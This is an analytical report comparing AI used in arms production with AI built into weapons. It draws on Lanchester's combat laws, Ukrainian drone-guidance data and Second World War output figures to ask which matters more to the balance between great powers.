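# AI in arms production and the balance of military power

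## The question and its terms

Armed forces can use artificial intelligence on the battlefield, where software picks out targets, steers drones and helps commanders decide. States can also use it in the shipyards, munitions plants, aircraft factories and repair depots that supply armed forces and replace what they lose. Most writing on military AI concerns the battlefield. In *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of how electricity changed armed forces, Ding and Dafoe remarked that scholars rarely discussed AI's effect on military power through industrial productivity. The question is whether AI that raises the output of ships, munitions and aircraft could matter more to the balance between great powers than AI built into weapons.

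Suppose a state faces two rivals, each of which launches 10,000 attack drones a month and hits a target with 20 percent of them, or 2,000 hits. Rival A installs better target-recognition software, which raises its hit rate to 60 percent. Rival B keeps its old software but uses AI in its factories to build three times as many drones. Each rival now makes 6,000 hits a month.

By that count the improvements are equal, but they differ in most other ways. Rival A's software can be installed on drones already in a warehouse, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. But it may quickly lose much of its value if the enemy finds a decoy that fools it, and its gains are limited because a hit rate can't exceed 100 percent. Rival B needs motors, batteries, explosives and workers for 20,000 more drones every month, and may wait a year or more for them, but its extra drones force the enemy to use more ammunition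 shooting them down. Equal hits also may not mean equal strength, because in some models of combat, notably Lanchester's square law, numbers count for more than quality.

Real gaps in output can be far wider than three to one. According to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a 2026 guest commentary by Andreas Urbanski for the British defense institute RUSI, Ukraine built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. The Pentagon had ordered 22,320 under its drone initiative and had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026. This compares a whole country's output with one American program, but even a generous correction for that would leave a very large gap.

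### Terms

The *military balance* is the relative ability of rival states to win, or avoid losing, a war against each other. One state's improvement therefore shifts the balance only to the extent that its rival lacks the same improvement.

The *defense industrial base* is the set of firms, government plants, workers and suppliers that make and repair a state's arms. Its boundaries are unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) includes every organization that provides the US Department of Defense with materials, products or services, even those that supply laptops or routine IT support. It cites a count of nearly 60,000 companies and about 1.1 million workers inside the United States in 2021. A much smaller group of firms matters most in a long war, and some of them are obscure suppliers of a single part.

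In this report, a *surge* is a fast rise in arms output from existing plants, achieved by adding shifts, workers and orders. *Mobilization* is the slower conversion of civilian industry to arms production, including the construction of new plants. Kyriakopoulos and Losman, in *The Economics of Mobilization in the Information Age* (2005), instead define mobilization as any shift of resources toward defense, and surge as the stage of it in which extra output can come only from existing capacity. Loidolt (2026), in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production*, complains that American regulations, service documents and academic work all define surge differently, and proposes defining it as a time-limited rise in production or delivery without full mobilization of the civilian economy. This report separates the two because AI would have to get more out of existing machines and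 workers in a surge, but help convert civilian factories, such as car plants, to products they have never made in a mobilization.

*Stock* is the number of weapons a state holds when war starts, and *flow* is the number it makes per month afterwards. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles, makes 50 a month and fires 200 a month. It runs out in a little under seven months. If it triples production to 150 a month, its missiles last twenty months. But if the war ends after three months, the extra production hardly matters, because the state would have had 550 missiles left without it. Stock can also substitute for flow. Kyriakopoulos and Losman point out that a state with the right stockpiles in the right places has less need to surge production.

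For large modern weapons, the flow of new production is very small compared with the stock. Cancian, Saxton and colleagues calculated in *Industrial Mobilization* (2020) that American industry would need an average of 8.4 years to replace the inventories of major weapon programs at surge rates, and 13.8 years at ordinary rates.

*Lead time* is the time from order to delivery. *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for a group of critical American munitions. Output and lead time can change independently. A plant might double its monthly missile output while the first missile of a new order still takes two years to arrive, because one component is slow to produce.

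The comparison depends on two terms. *AI in production* is AI that helps to design, plan, make, inspect or repair arms, including AI that controls robots. An *AI weapon* is a weapon or command system whose performance in combat depends on AI. Actual cases can be hard to classify under these definitions.

### Where the distinction blurs

The most difficult case is a drone that is cheap because AI has removed the pilot. The US Air Force hopes to field thousands of uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, whose pilots direct them. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes these jets as autonomous and more affordable. A jet without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or oxygen supply, and losing one does not mean losing someone who took years to train. The air force can therefore buy more jets with the same budget, which looks like a gain in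 production.

Yet the saving comes from software that does the pilot's job in flight, not from any improvement in the factory, and without that software the cheap jet is useless. AI in the weapon is also what makes it worthwhile to have large numbers of small drones. CSET's *Replicator*, an analysis by a Georgetown University center of a Pentagon program for fielding cheap autonomous systems in large numbers, treats autonomy as necessary because it lets a force control so many machines at once. The program's drones are meant to be attritable, that is, cheap enough that their owner can accept losing them.

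AI can also be used to design missiles that are easier to manufacture. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025) recounts how American industrialists simplified many designs in the Second World War so that plants could produce them faster. Hacker wants the Pentagon to make ease of production a design requirement for new munitions, alongside speed, range and survivability. An AI tool that cuts the number of parts in a missile, or replaces a scarce alloy with a common one, counts as AI in production because its work is finished long before the missile is fired. The same tool is harder to classify if it finds a shape that flies farther. That missile contains no AI either, but the tool has improved its quality without increasing the number the plant makes.

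AI that schedules aircraft repair can increase the number of usable aircraft without enlarging the fleet. Suppose an air force owns 100 fighters, of which 60 are fit to fly on a given day, and better scheduling of parts and mechanics raises that to 75. At the old rate, it would have had to buy 25 more fighters to have 75 fit to fly. The conventional definition of the defense industrial base, which Kyriakopoulos and Losman quote, covers maintenance as well as manufacturing, so repair belongs with production. But if the program also decides which aircraft fly which mission, that part of it is a command system.

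A workable rule is to imagine switching off the AI at the moment of battle, when the weapon is already built and ready for use. If the weapon or the commander directing it does worse, the AI counts as an AI weapon. If the weapon performs just as well, but without AI the state would have had fewer of them or had them later, the AI counts as AI in production. Under this rule, the pilotless jet is an AI weapon, and its low price belongs in that category too. If AI-guided robots also speed up the line that builds it, the extra jets per month count toward production, as do the missile with fewer parts and the repaired fighter. The missile that flies farther also counts as AI in production, but it is not evidence for a claim about output.

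This distinction is different from the older dispute over whether to buy a few advanced weapons or many cheap ones, which CSBA's *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* (2024) discusses, because AI weapons can increase numbers, as the pilotless jet shows, and AI used to design weapons can improve quality.

### The argument in six premises

The case that AI in production could matter more than AI weapons needs all of the following to be true.

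1. Output decides long wars between great powers. The side that makes more arms usually wins, or at least avoids defeat, and does so partly because it makes more.
2. AI raises factory output. Plants that adopt it make more goods with the workers, machines and materials they can get.
3. The gains reach arms plants. What works in a car or phone factory also works in a shipyard or a rocket-motor plant, with its small batches, explosives and long testing.
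4. They arrive before the war is decided.
5. Rivals gain unequally.
6. The total effect exceeds that of AI weapons.

The conclusion fails if any of the first five premises fails badly. If fleets and stockpiles settle the war in its first two months, better factories won't affect the outcome. If AI doubles the output of consumer goods but the same scarce component still limits missile production, the military gets no more missiles. The premise about AI weapons is different because it is a comparison. If only that premise fails, AI in production still shifts the balance, but by less than AI weapons do.

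Partial failures also add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises factory output in general by 50 percent, that arms plants get a third of that gain, and that it arrives halfway through the war. The state then makes about 8 percent more arms over the whole war. If its rival makes 6 percent more, the state's output relative to its rival's rises by only about 2 percent. Every premise could therefore hold in a weak form and the effect could still be too small to notice. The exception would be if small leads compound, as they might in an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of output once machines can build and run factories without human labor.

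If AI raises arms production by the same percentage in two rival states, the balance between them stays roughly the same, but it shifts somewhat toward the state that relies more on new production than on its stockpile. Suppose one state starts a war with 1,000 missiles and makes 50 a month, while its rival starts with 500 and makes 100. After ten months, each has had 1,500 missiles to use. If AI doubles production in both countries, the totals become 2,000 and 2,500, which gives the rival the advantage.

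### Who holds which view

Several American institutions put industrial capacity first. The Defense Science Board's *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2026), an official study, describes the fighting in Ukraine as a reminder that prolonged war strains industry in a way the United States has not experienced since the Second World War. The American Enterprise Institute's *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (2026) argues that the outcome of a long war depends on who can replace losses and scale up production, as well as on who starts stronger. The Hoover Institution's *The Defense Industrial Base* finds no good historical example, apart from the late Cold War, of a country deterring a great-power rival that had a stronger arms industry merely by showing off better technology.

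These arguments bear on the premise that output, whatever its cause, decides long wars, and much less on whether AI would raise output. Although Hacker warns planners against "technological fetishism", he does think better automation, 3D printing and software-driven manufacturing may allow production rates once thought impossible. Testing that hope requires evidence from factories.

Others focus on AI's use in combat. Scale AI argued in a report covered by The Washington Times (2026) that a real advantage will come from faster decisions by humans and machines working together, not from larger drone swarms alone. The company sells AI to the military, so it has an interest in that answer. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2026), offers a more careful version. The four competitions are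 quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. Production is not among them, but the RAND team advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, which depends on producing weapons in large numbers.

Ding and Dafoe don't fit neatly into either group. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of an economy and keeps improving, and they think autonomous weapons get too much attention. But they expect AI to have large effects on communications, intelligence, logistics and command as well as industry, and they do not rank the industrial effect above the rest. Their work supports taking production seriously, which is a weaker claim than the sixth premise.

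A third view holds that the two cannot be separated. Urbanski, in the RUSI commentary, defines military power in a war of machines as the capacity to combine AI with robotics and build the result at scale. Horowitz and Kahn, in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* (2026), write of "precise mass", the use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous systems in high volume. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that mass production of autonomous drones would require a huge expansion of manufacturing and substitutes for Chinese components, and that those substitutes do not yet exist.

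The drone example supports this view. Better recognition alone adds 4,000 hits a month, and tripled production alone adds the same number. A rival that makes both improvements launches 30,000 drones at a 60 percent hit rate and scores 18,000 hits, a gain of 16,000. Half of that gain comes only from combining the two improvements, and any way of dividing that half between them is arbitrary.

The remaining question is whether a state would gain more next from better drone software or from more drone factories. It gains most from improving whichever is weaker. Urbanski credits the United States with a lead in autonomy software, but the drone deliveries he reports suggest that it has relatively few drones, so it would probably gain more from factories.

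## How AI weapons change the trade between numbers and quality

In the earlier example, tripling the hit rate of a state's drones helped exactly as much as tripling the number of drones, because each drone flew alone at a target that did not shoot back. But when forces shoot at each other, an extra tank or fighter adds more than its own shots, because it kills enemies that would otherwise have killed the units around it. Around the start of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much more, and analysts still use his equations to weigh numbers against quality.

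### Two laws of attrition

Let A and B be the numbers of units that two forces have left at a given moment. Let a be the rate at which one unit of force A destroys units of force B, and b the rate at which one unit of B destroys units of A. These rates measure quality. They cover protection as well as firepower, since a unit that is hard to hit lowers the enemy's rate. If every unit can fire at the enemy throughout, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

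dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, which removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives:

aA² − bB² = constant

The constant never changes sign, so only one force can reach zero. If aA² is larger than bB² at the start, force A wins and has √(A² − (b/a)B²) units left. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength is its quality per unit times the square of its numbers.

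A larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so numbers count twice. A force outnumbered two to one therefore needs four times the quality to match its enemy, and a force outnumbered three to one needs nine times. Thayer Watkins of San José State University retells Lanchester's example, in which one machine gunner is as effective as sixteen riflemen. Replacing 1,000 riflemen still takes 250 machine gunners, four times the number given by dividing 1,000 by sixteen.

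The result changes when troops fire without knowing exactly where the enemy is, as when artillery shells a wood. Hits then depend on how many shells land and how many soldiers are in the wood, so each side's losses are proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers, with dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB. Dividing one equation by the other cancels AB and shows that aA − bB stays constant. Under this linear law, strength is quality times numbers, and a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the quality to match its enemy. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also applies a linear law to ancient combat with hand weapons, where soldiers at the back could not reach the enemy.

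Which law applies depends mostly on what firing units know about their targets. According to The Dupuy Institute, which studies data from historical battles, the square law fits when units know where their opponents are and can switch to a new target after each kill. The linear law fits when they know only the general area. AI could therefore change which law applies. Software that finds and tracks individual targets turns area fire into aimed fire, which makes numbers worth more. Camouflage and decoys make targets harder to locate, which brings the battle closer to the linear law again.

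### RAND's 300 aircraft against 950

In their January 2026 study for RAND, Burdette and colleagues apply the square law to a fight between 300 highly lethal autonomous fighters and 950 simpler drones. The 300 lose despite a nine-to-one edge in quality, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. The advanced force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the simple force has 950², or 902,500. The simple force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference. Under the linear law, it would have needed 2,700 aircraft to break even, and its 950 would have destroyed only about 106 of the advanced fighters before being wiped out.

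The square-law result, in which 950 simple aircraft defeat 300 advanced jets, holds only if "nine to one" is the ratio of killing rates, so that one advanced jet destroys simple aircraft nine times as fast as one simple aircraft destroys advanced jets. ScienceBlog instead describes each advanced jet as able to kill nine enemies for every one lost. Taken literally, that would let 300 jets destroy 2,700 aircraft, and the 950 would have no chance. With equal numbers on each side, a nine-to-one ratio of killing rates produces nine kills per loss at first. With 300 against 950, it produces 2.8 kills per loss at first and an average of about 2.2 over the battle. A kill ratio from a real air war already reflects how many aircraft each side had, so an analyst can't use it in the formula as the ratio of killing rates.

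The result is also fragile, because 950 is only slightly more than the 900 that would produce a draw. Small changes reverse it:

| Change to the example | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| None (square law, all aircraft fight at once) | Simple force | about 304 |
| Edge of 11 to 1 | Advanced force | about 89 |
| The 950 arrive in two waves of 475 | Advanced force | about 200 |
| Linear law | Advanced force | about 194 |

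The case of the two waves matters most for factories. Under the square law, units count for more when they fight at the same time, but new production arrives in instalments. A state gets much less from its new aircraft if it sends each month's output straight into the fight than if it saves them up, provided it can wait. The basic equations leave out reinforcements. If force B receives p new units a month, its equation becomes dB/dt = −aA + p, and it stops shrinking once p matches its losses. Production can therefore sustain a force without giving it the concentrated numbers that would win quickly.

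RAND's historical case is the Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, against the propeller-driven American P-51D in 1945. Burdette and colleagues put the German jet's advantage at roughly nine to one, which three times as many P-51Ds would have canceled. They treat that as about the largest edge a state can expect against a sophisticated rival. But one aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for a limit on what AI could do. American pilots also avoided the jet's speed advantage by attacking many Me 262s during takeoff and landing, when they were slow.

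Robotic fighters may let the side that relies on numbers spend less in total than its opponent, when in the past it usually had to spend more. According to ScienceBlog, RAND estimates that a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American uncrewed jet, would cost 4.7 times less than a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter. Three such robots would match one aircraft with a nine-to-one edge in quality and would together cost 64 percent as much as a J-20. RAND adds that air forces could store robotic aircraft for years and test them occasionally, as they do with missiles, which would save the cost of flying them to keep pilots in practice.

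That saving disappears if the robot's price rises by more than 57 percent, because three would then cost more than one J-20. An essay in War on the Rocks gives reasons to expect some increase. An uncrewed fighter still needs speed, range, sensors, weapons, countermeasures and some radar-absorbing material. Estimates for the US Air Force's first uncrewed fighters run from just over $20 million to $30 million or more each, and Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said the second batch could cost 20 to 30 percent more than the first. That is close to the price of a late-model F-16, which carries a pilot, according to the essay. If air forces keep adding features, they could end up with a small number of expensive robots.

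### What the equations leave out

The square law holds only when the two forces are exposed to each other and every unit can target the enemy, as *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) explains. Modern forces work hard to prevent this. If the 300 fighters carry longer-range missiles, they can fire several volleys before the 950 can fire at all, and the simple force's killing rate is zero until then.

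*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found a sharp threshold of this kind by simulating one drone swarm attacking another. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The simulation covers a single scenario with fixed rules of flight, so that factor may not carry over to real swarms. But it shows how a large number of cheap drones could be almost useless because they fall short in one capability.

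How a force is organized also affects whether it wins. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) models forces that move strength between connected units during battle. In the model, a force with a well-designed network could beat an equally large, randomly organized opponent with more firepower. *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton* compares Lanchester's predictions with a simulation in which individual units move and fight on a grid. In some of the simulated battles, the larger force did not get the better ratio of enemy losses to its own that the square law predicts.

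Missile attacks follow a different pattern because the shots arrive in bursts and defenders shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, calculated a fleet's losses in one exchange by subtracting the missiles it shoots down from the enemy missiles on target, then dividing by the number of hits needed to disable a ship. If ten ships fire four missiles each at eight ships that can each stop three, 16 missiles get through. At two hits per ship, all eight ships are out of action. If better software lets each ship stop five missiles, none get through. A modest gain in numbers can also be decisive. If a city can shoot down 300 drones a night, 100 get through when the enemy sends 400, and 200 when it sends 500, so 25 percent more drones do twice the damage.

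Much of the square law's bonus for numbers comes from weapons that survive to shoot again. The small explosive drones used in Ukraine can't do this, because each is used up whether or not it hits. For single attacks on undefended targets, multiplying the number of drones by their hit rate is a better guide than the square law, so the two count equally. In mass attacks on a defended target, numbers count for more than hit rate, at least once the defenders run short of ammunition or time.

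The historical evidence for the equations is weak. The Dupuy Institute describes how a researcher named Willard analyzed two sets of battle data and found that the ratio of forces was a poor predictor of who won. Willard noted that large battles consist of many smaller fights, so each side's total may reveal little about who outnumbered whom in the fights that mattered.

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the way a force fights usually affects the outcome more than its numbers or technology. In his account, battlefield firepower has been enough since about 1918 to destroy any force that moves in the open. Armies survive it by using methods that Biddle calls the modern system. Troops disperse, use cover, advance in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and combine infantry, armor and artillery. Defenders spread their positions in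 depth and keep reserves. These methods are hard to learn, and many armies never master them.

Biddle tests the argument on battles whose results differed from what numbers or technology would have predicted. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, British forces had far more tanks and complete command of the air, but their attack stalled against a deep German defense. In the Gulf War of 1991, American technology helped destroy Iraqi armor with very few American losses, but Biddle attributes much of this result to Iraqi errors. For example, Iraqi crews piled loose sand around their tanks, which revealed their positions but could not stop a shell. In this account, better weapons mainly make an enemy's mistakes more damaging, and they achieve much less against a skilled enemy.

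If Biddle is right, AI in production and AI weapons both matter less than their supporters expect, because both are material advantages. His argument is weaker for two forces of similar skill, since numbers and technology may then be the main differences left. AI might also change skill itself, because an army can copy software that flies like its best pilot. There is some evidence on this from Ukraine.

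### Hit rates with and without AI guidance

The most cited figures come from Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025; covered in Breaking Defense, 2025). Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' hit rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by live video.

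The AI steers only the last stretch of the drone's flight. Russian jammers around a valuable target drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 meters, so an ordinary drone loses contact with its pilot just before impact. Hills or buildings can also block the signal, and video delays of two to three seconds make moving targets harder to hit. With AI guidance, the pilot finds the target on screen and locks on from outside the jammed zone. A small computer on the drone then follows the target's image and steers the rest of the way without a radio link. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module with a camera and computer for this purpose at $50 to $100.

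According to CSIS, the better guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, which fits the hit rates. For the army, this is like a fivefold rise in drone production at a small extra cost per drone.

The figures deserve some caution because they come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, who agreed that they were right. No one ran a trial that randomly assigned guided and unguided drones to similar missions. Units that received AI drones early may have been better to begin with, or may have saved those drones for easier targets. The gain is also smaller for very skilled pilots, closer to twofold, because Bondar's interviewees said these pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time. A hit is not always a kill, because the software can bring a drone to a tank without picking out the weak part of its armor.

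The 80 percent figure also predates the evidence for it. The Christian Science Monitor cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units were hitting 30 to 50 percent of targets, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. The official predicted that AI would raise this to about 80 percent. Later, the founder of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using the company's products had gone from 20 to 80 percent, but this was a preliminary result reported by the seller. These sources may be confirming one another, or they may be repeating a number that is well known in a small industry. A large improvement seems likely because the guidance deals directly with jamming, but a two- to fourfold increase is easier to defend than a fivefold or greater one.

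*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) cites a Russian claim that the Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000, had hit 77.7 percent of its targets by mid-2024. Some Lancets carry smuggled American Nvidia computing modules for autonomous targeting. The figure comes with no comparable rate for Lancets that lack AI, and a military has little reason to publicize its misses.

Newer reports focus more on how widely AI drones are used than on how accurate they are. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found the Russian and Ukrainian armies still adding limited machine-learning functions, such as target locking, as steps toward drones that rely fully on AI. Around the same time, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks, although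 makers advertised target locks on vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometers an hour. A year later, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) described fixed-wing drones with AI targeting that had been striking Russian supply convoys since the spring, up to about 150 miles behind the front.

That campaign is large. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) reported in September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 of one model, the Hornet, in three months. The Russian-language service Radio Svoboda, whose journalists watched one Ukrainian unit at work, reported that 86 percent of drones reach the target. Reaching a target is easier than destroying it, and one unit may not be typical.

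It is also hard to tell how much of the success is due to AI. Korshak (2026), in *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia*, credits newer and better drones but thinks the campaign ultimately depends on the pilots, as aviation always has. That is close to Biddle's view. Bondar, however, found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, which suggests that the software replaces some of the skill that used to separate a 10 percent pilot from a 50 percent pilot. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported that AI could guide drones and missiles through jamming but still could not fully replace an operator.

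### Targeting software and uncrewed jets

There is much less evidence for AI that helps choose targets. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) says that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike plans. This shows that the software works at scale, but not how many targets the same staff would have struck without it, or whether they would have chosen better or worse ones. Faster targeting also uses up munitions faster, since every target needs at least one weapon. If planners can identify more targets than the stockpile can cover, striking more of them requires making more munitions.

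Uncrewed combat aircraft have passed tests, but they have no combat record from which to estimate a quality ratio for Lanchester's equations. The US Air Force's two prototype robotic wingmen, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In a test that December that also involved crewed aircraft, Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force destroyed a target drone with a missile fired from an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat. One successful shot at a target that isn't fighting back shows that the parts work together, but it is little evidence of how the aircraft would do against a capable enemy.

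Planners still rely mostly on wargames to weigh numbers against quality. In July 2023 the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, had three teams use uncrewed aircraft as sensors, decoys, jammers and weapon carriers in a simulated war with China. The exercise suggested that cheaper models were the better buy, according to Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024). The result agrees with RAND's, but people who run a wargame have to assume how well each aircraft performs, and those assumptions can decide the outcome.

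### How long an edge lasts

AI guidance restored the accuracy that FPV drones had lost. The official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 said that hit rates had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, mainly because of jamming. Jamming was also a problem for the American drone maker Skydio. CSIS reports that its older X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies, which were safe enough in Iraq and Afghanistan but easy for Russia to jam. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that can resist jamming and fly without GPS.

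AI guidance can defeat jamming because it works without a radio link, so the enemy has to fool the camera instead. Ukrainian engineers told CSIS that they keep retraining their recognition models because Russia keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. If nine decoys surround each real gun and the software can't tell them apart, a drone with a 75 percent hit rate strikes a real gun only 7.5 percent of the time. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help armies hide their forces as well as find the enemy's, by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. A state with spare factory capacity can also make a great many decoys.

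Countermeasures also become less effective over time. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reported on December 3 that Russian guided bombs had become significantly more accurate during the year despite Ukrainian jamming. The researchers attribute the improvement to modernized satellite technology. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes how Ukraine was getting closer to managing waves of Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones, when Russia began sending more jet-powered ones that fly faster and higher. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of the jet drones by late September. President Zelenskyy said that Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. Russia's planned response to better defenses therefore includes large-scale production. At a 55 percent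 interception rate, 45 of every 100 drones get through. If Ukraine raised the rate to 77.5 percent, Russia would have to launch twice as many to do the same damage.

Rivals can also copy a technical advantage. Bondar's interviewees said that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software on board much harder to reproduce. Ruzic says Russian engineers can field a modification within weeks of observing a radar emission or heat signature. Russian specialists have also examined captured Bumblebees, AI-guided drones that had made more than 1,000 combat flights for Ukraine by spring 2025, and praised the quality of their parts. Encryption may protect the software less than it seems to, because Ukrainian companies build on publicly available vision models that Russia can also use. Ukraine's advantage lies more in its combat data and how quickly it turns that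 data into updates, though Russia has combat data too. Scharre (2026) argues that the United States in particular can't expect a lead in drones and AI as lasting as the one it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

How quickly an army benefits from new software depends on the hardware it has already installed. Developers in Ukraine work close to the units and send out updates during the fighting, and Ruzic notes that German contractors do so as well. An update can improve a drone almost overnight if the drone already carries a suitable computer and camera. Otherwise it needs new parts, and fitting one targeting kit to a new model of drone took several weeks to a month, according to CSIS.

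AI guidance therefore spread slowly through Ukraine's drone force at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If guided drones hit 75 percent of the time and others 15 percent, adding AI to that share raised the average hit rate of the whole force only from 15 to 15.3 percent. Large-scale use came in 2025, after companies such as Vyriy began what Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, describes as mass production of drones with the guidance built in. AI software costs almost nothing to copy, but its effect on the war depended on factories producing compatible hardware.

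### Cheap AI weapons and the value of output

Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap, attritable drones, each just good enough for its part of the mission, could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that autonomous systems could combine better technology with greater numbers, after decades in which American weapons became more expensive and fewer.

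On this view, AI weapons make factories matter more. An extra 10,000 drones produce 1,500 more hits at a hit rate of 15 percent and 7,500 more at 75 percent, so a state with good guidance has a stronger reason to build more plants. AI also eases the shortage of skilled pilots, which would otherwise leave many of the extra drones in storage. If better sensors and targeting also move more of the fighting towards the square law, numbers will matter even more.

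The reply uses the same figures. A state with poor guidance would need 50,000 drones to match what its rival does with 10,000, along with the motors, explosives and crews for them. The rival achieves this with a module that costs $50 to $100 per drone. As long as an army's hit rate is low, better software is by far the cheaper way to get more hits. If the army built more factories first, most of the extra drones would miss. The simulated swarm with too little range is the extreme case, in which large numbers of drones have almost no effect.

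Once the guidance works, adding drones can increase hits more than improving the guidance further. An army whose drones already hit 75 percent of the time can gain at most a third more hits from better guidance, while the number of drones has no such limit. If the enemy then finds a decoy that cuts the rate to 25 percent, a software fix could triple the hits by restoring the old rate, and will probably arrive sooner than a new factory.

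## How arms production rose in the Second World War, and how far it decided the outcome

The Second World War provides the main historical evidence on whether output decides long wars. Six great powers turned much of their industry over to weapons and recorded what they made. Their records also show how much more a plant could produce with the workers and machines it already had, which is the kind of gain that AI in production would have to deliver.

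### Allied and Axis output

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) lists the weapons that each great power built each year. The totals here are the sums of its figures for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on one side, and Germany, Italy and Japan on the other.

| Year | Combat aircraft (Allies / Axis) | Ratio | Tanks and self-propelled guns (Allies / Axis) | Ratio | Major warships (Allies / Axis) | Ratio |
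|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 22,800 / 15,100 | 1.5 | 10,500 / 4,800 | 2.2 | 842 / 286 | 2.9 |
| 1942 | 64,300 / 20,700 | 3.1 | 60,000 / 7,400 | 8.1 | 2,112 / 398 | 5.3 |
| 1943 | 105,200 / 34,700 | 3.0 | 70,100 / 11,500 | 6.1 | 2,891 / 540 | 5.4 |
| 1944 | 130,000 / 55,100 | 2.4 | 54,100 / 18,700 | 2.9 | 2,458 / 437 | 5.6 |

The 1941 row understates Allied production because Harrison's aircraft and tank figures cover only six months of that year for the Soviet Union and just one month for the United States. The tank totals leave out Italy, which has no yearly figures but built only about 3,000 tanks in the whole war. The warship columns are the least informative, since a submarine counts as much as an aircraft carrier and Germany's entries are all submarines.

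Raymond Goldsmith, a former official of the American War Production Board, valued every country's munitions at 1944 American prices, so a heavy bomber counts for more than a light fighter. By his estimates, reproduced in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988), the Allies (including Canada) made 2.5 times as much as the Axis (excluding Italy) in 1941, 3.6 times as much in 1942 and 1943, and 3.1 times as much in 1944. American output rose 28-fold between 1940 and 1944, from $1.5 billion to $42 billion, while Germany's rose from $6 billion to $17 billion.

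The Allies had a larger lead in weapons production than in GDP. In 1942, the Allied great powers had 2.1 times the GDP of the Axis powers and occupied France, by Harrison's corrected figures, but they built three times as many aircraft and eight times as many tanks.

A lead in yearly output took time to become a lead in total numbers. In Harrison's figures, each side built about 32,000 combat aircraft from 1939 to 1941. In 1942 the Allies built three times as many as the Axis, but at the end of that year their running total was only 1.8 times the Axis total. By the end of 1944 it was 2.3 times the Axis total.

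### The argument that output won the war

Harrison divides the war into two periods and concludes that "ultimately, economics determined the outcome." Until late 1941 or 1942, depending on the theater, Germany and Japan used surprise, speed and more capable troops to defeat a coalition with more people and a larger economy. When these victories failed to end the war, it became a contest of attrition, and the Allies could replace losses and survive mistakes that would have ruined their enemies.

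Harrison thinks the Allies never caught up in fighting quality, and that German and Japanese forces would still have beaten equal numbers of opponents late in the war. In this account, the British and Americans therefore spent 1942 and 1943 building up a three-to-one advantage in soldiers and weapons. Under Lanchester's square law, that is enough to cancel a ninefold edge in quality, but the law may not describe these campaigns.

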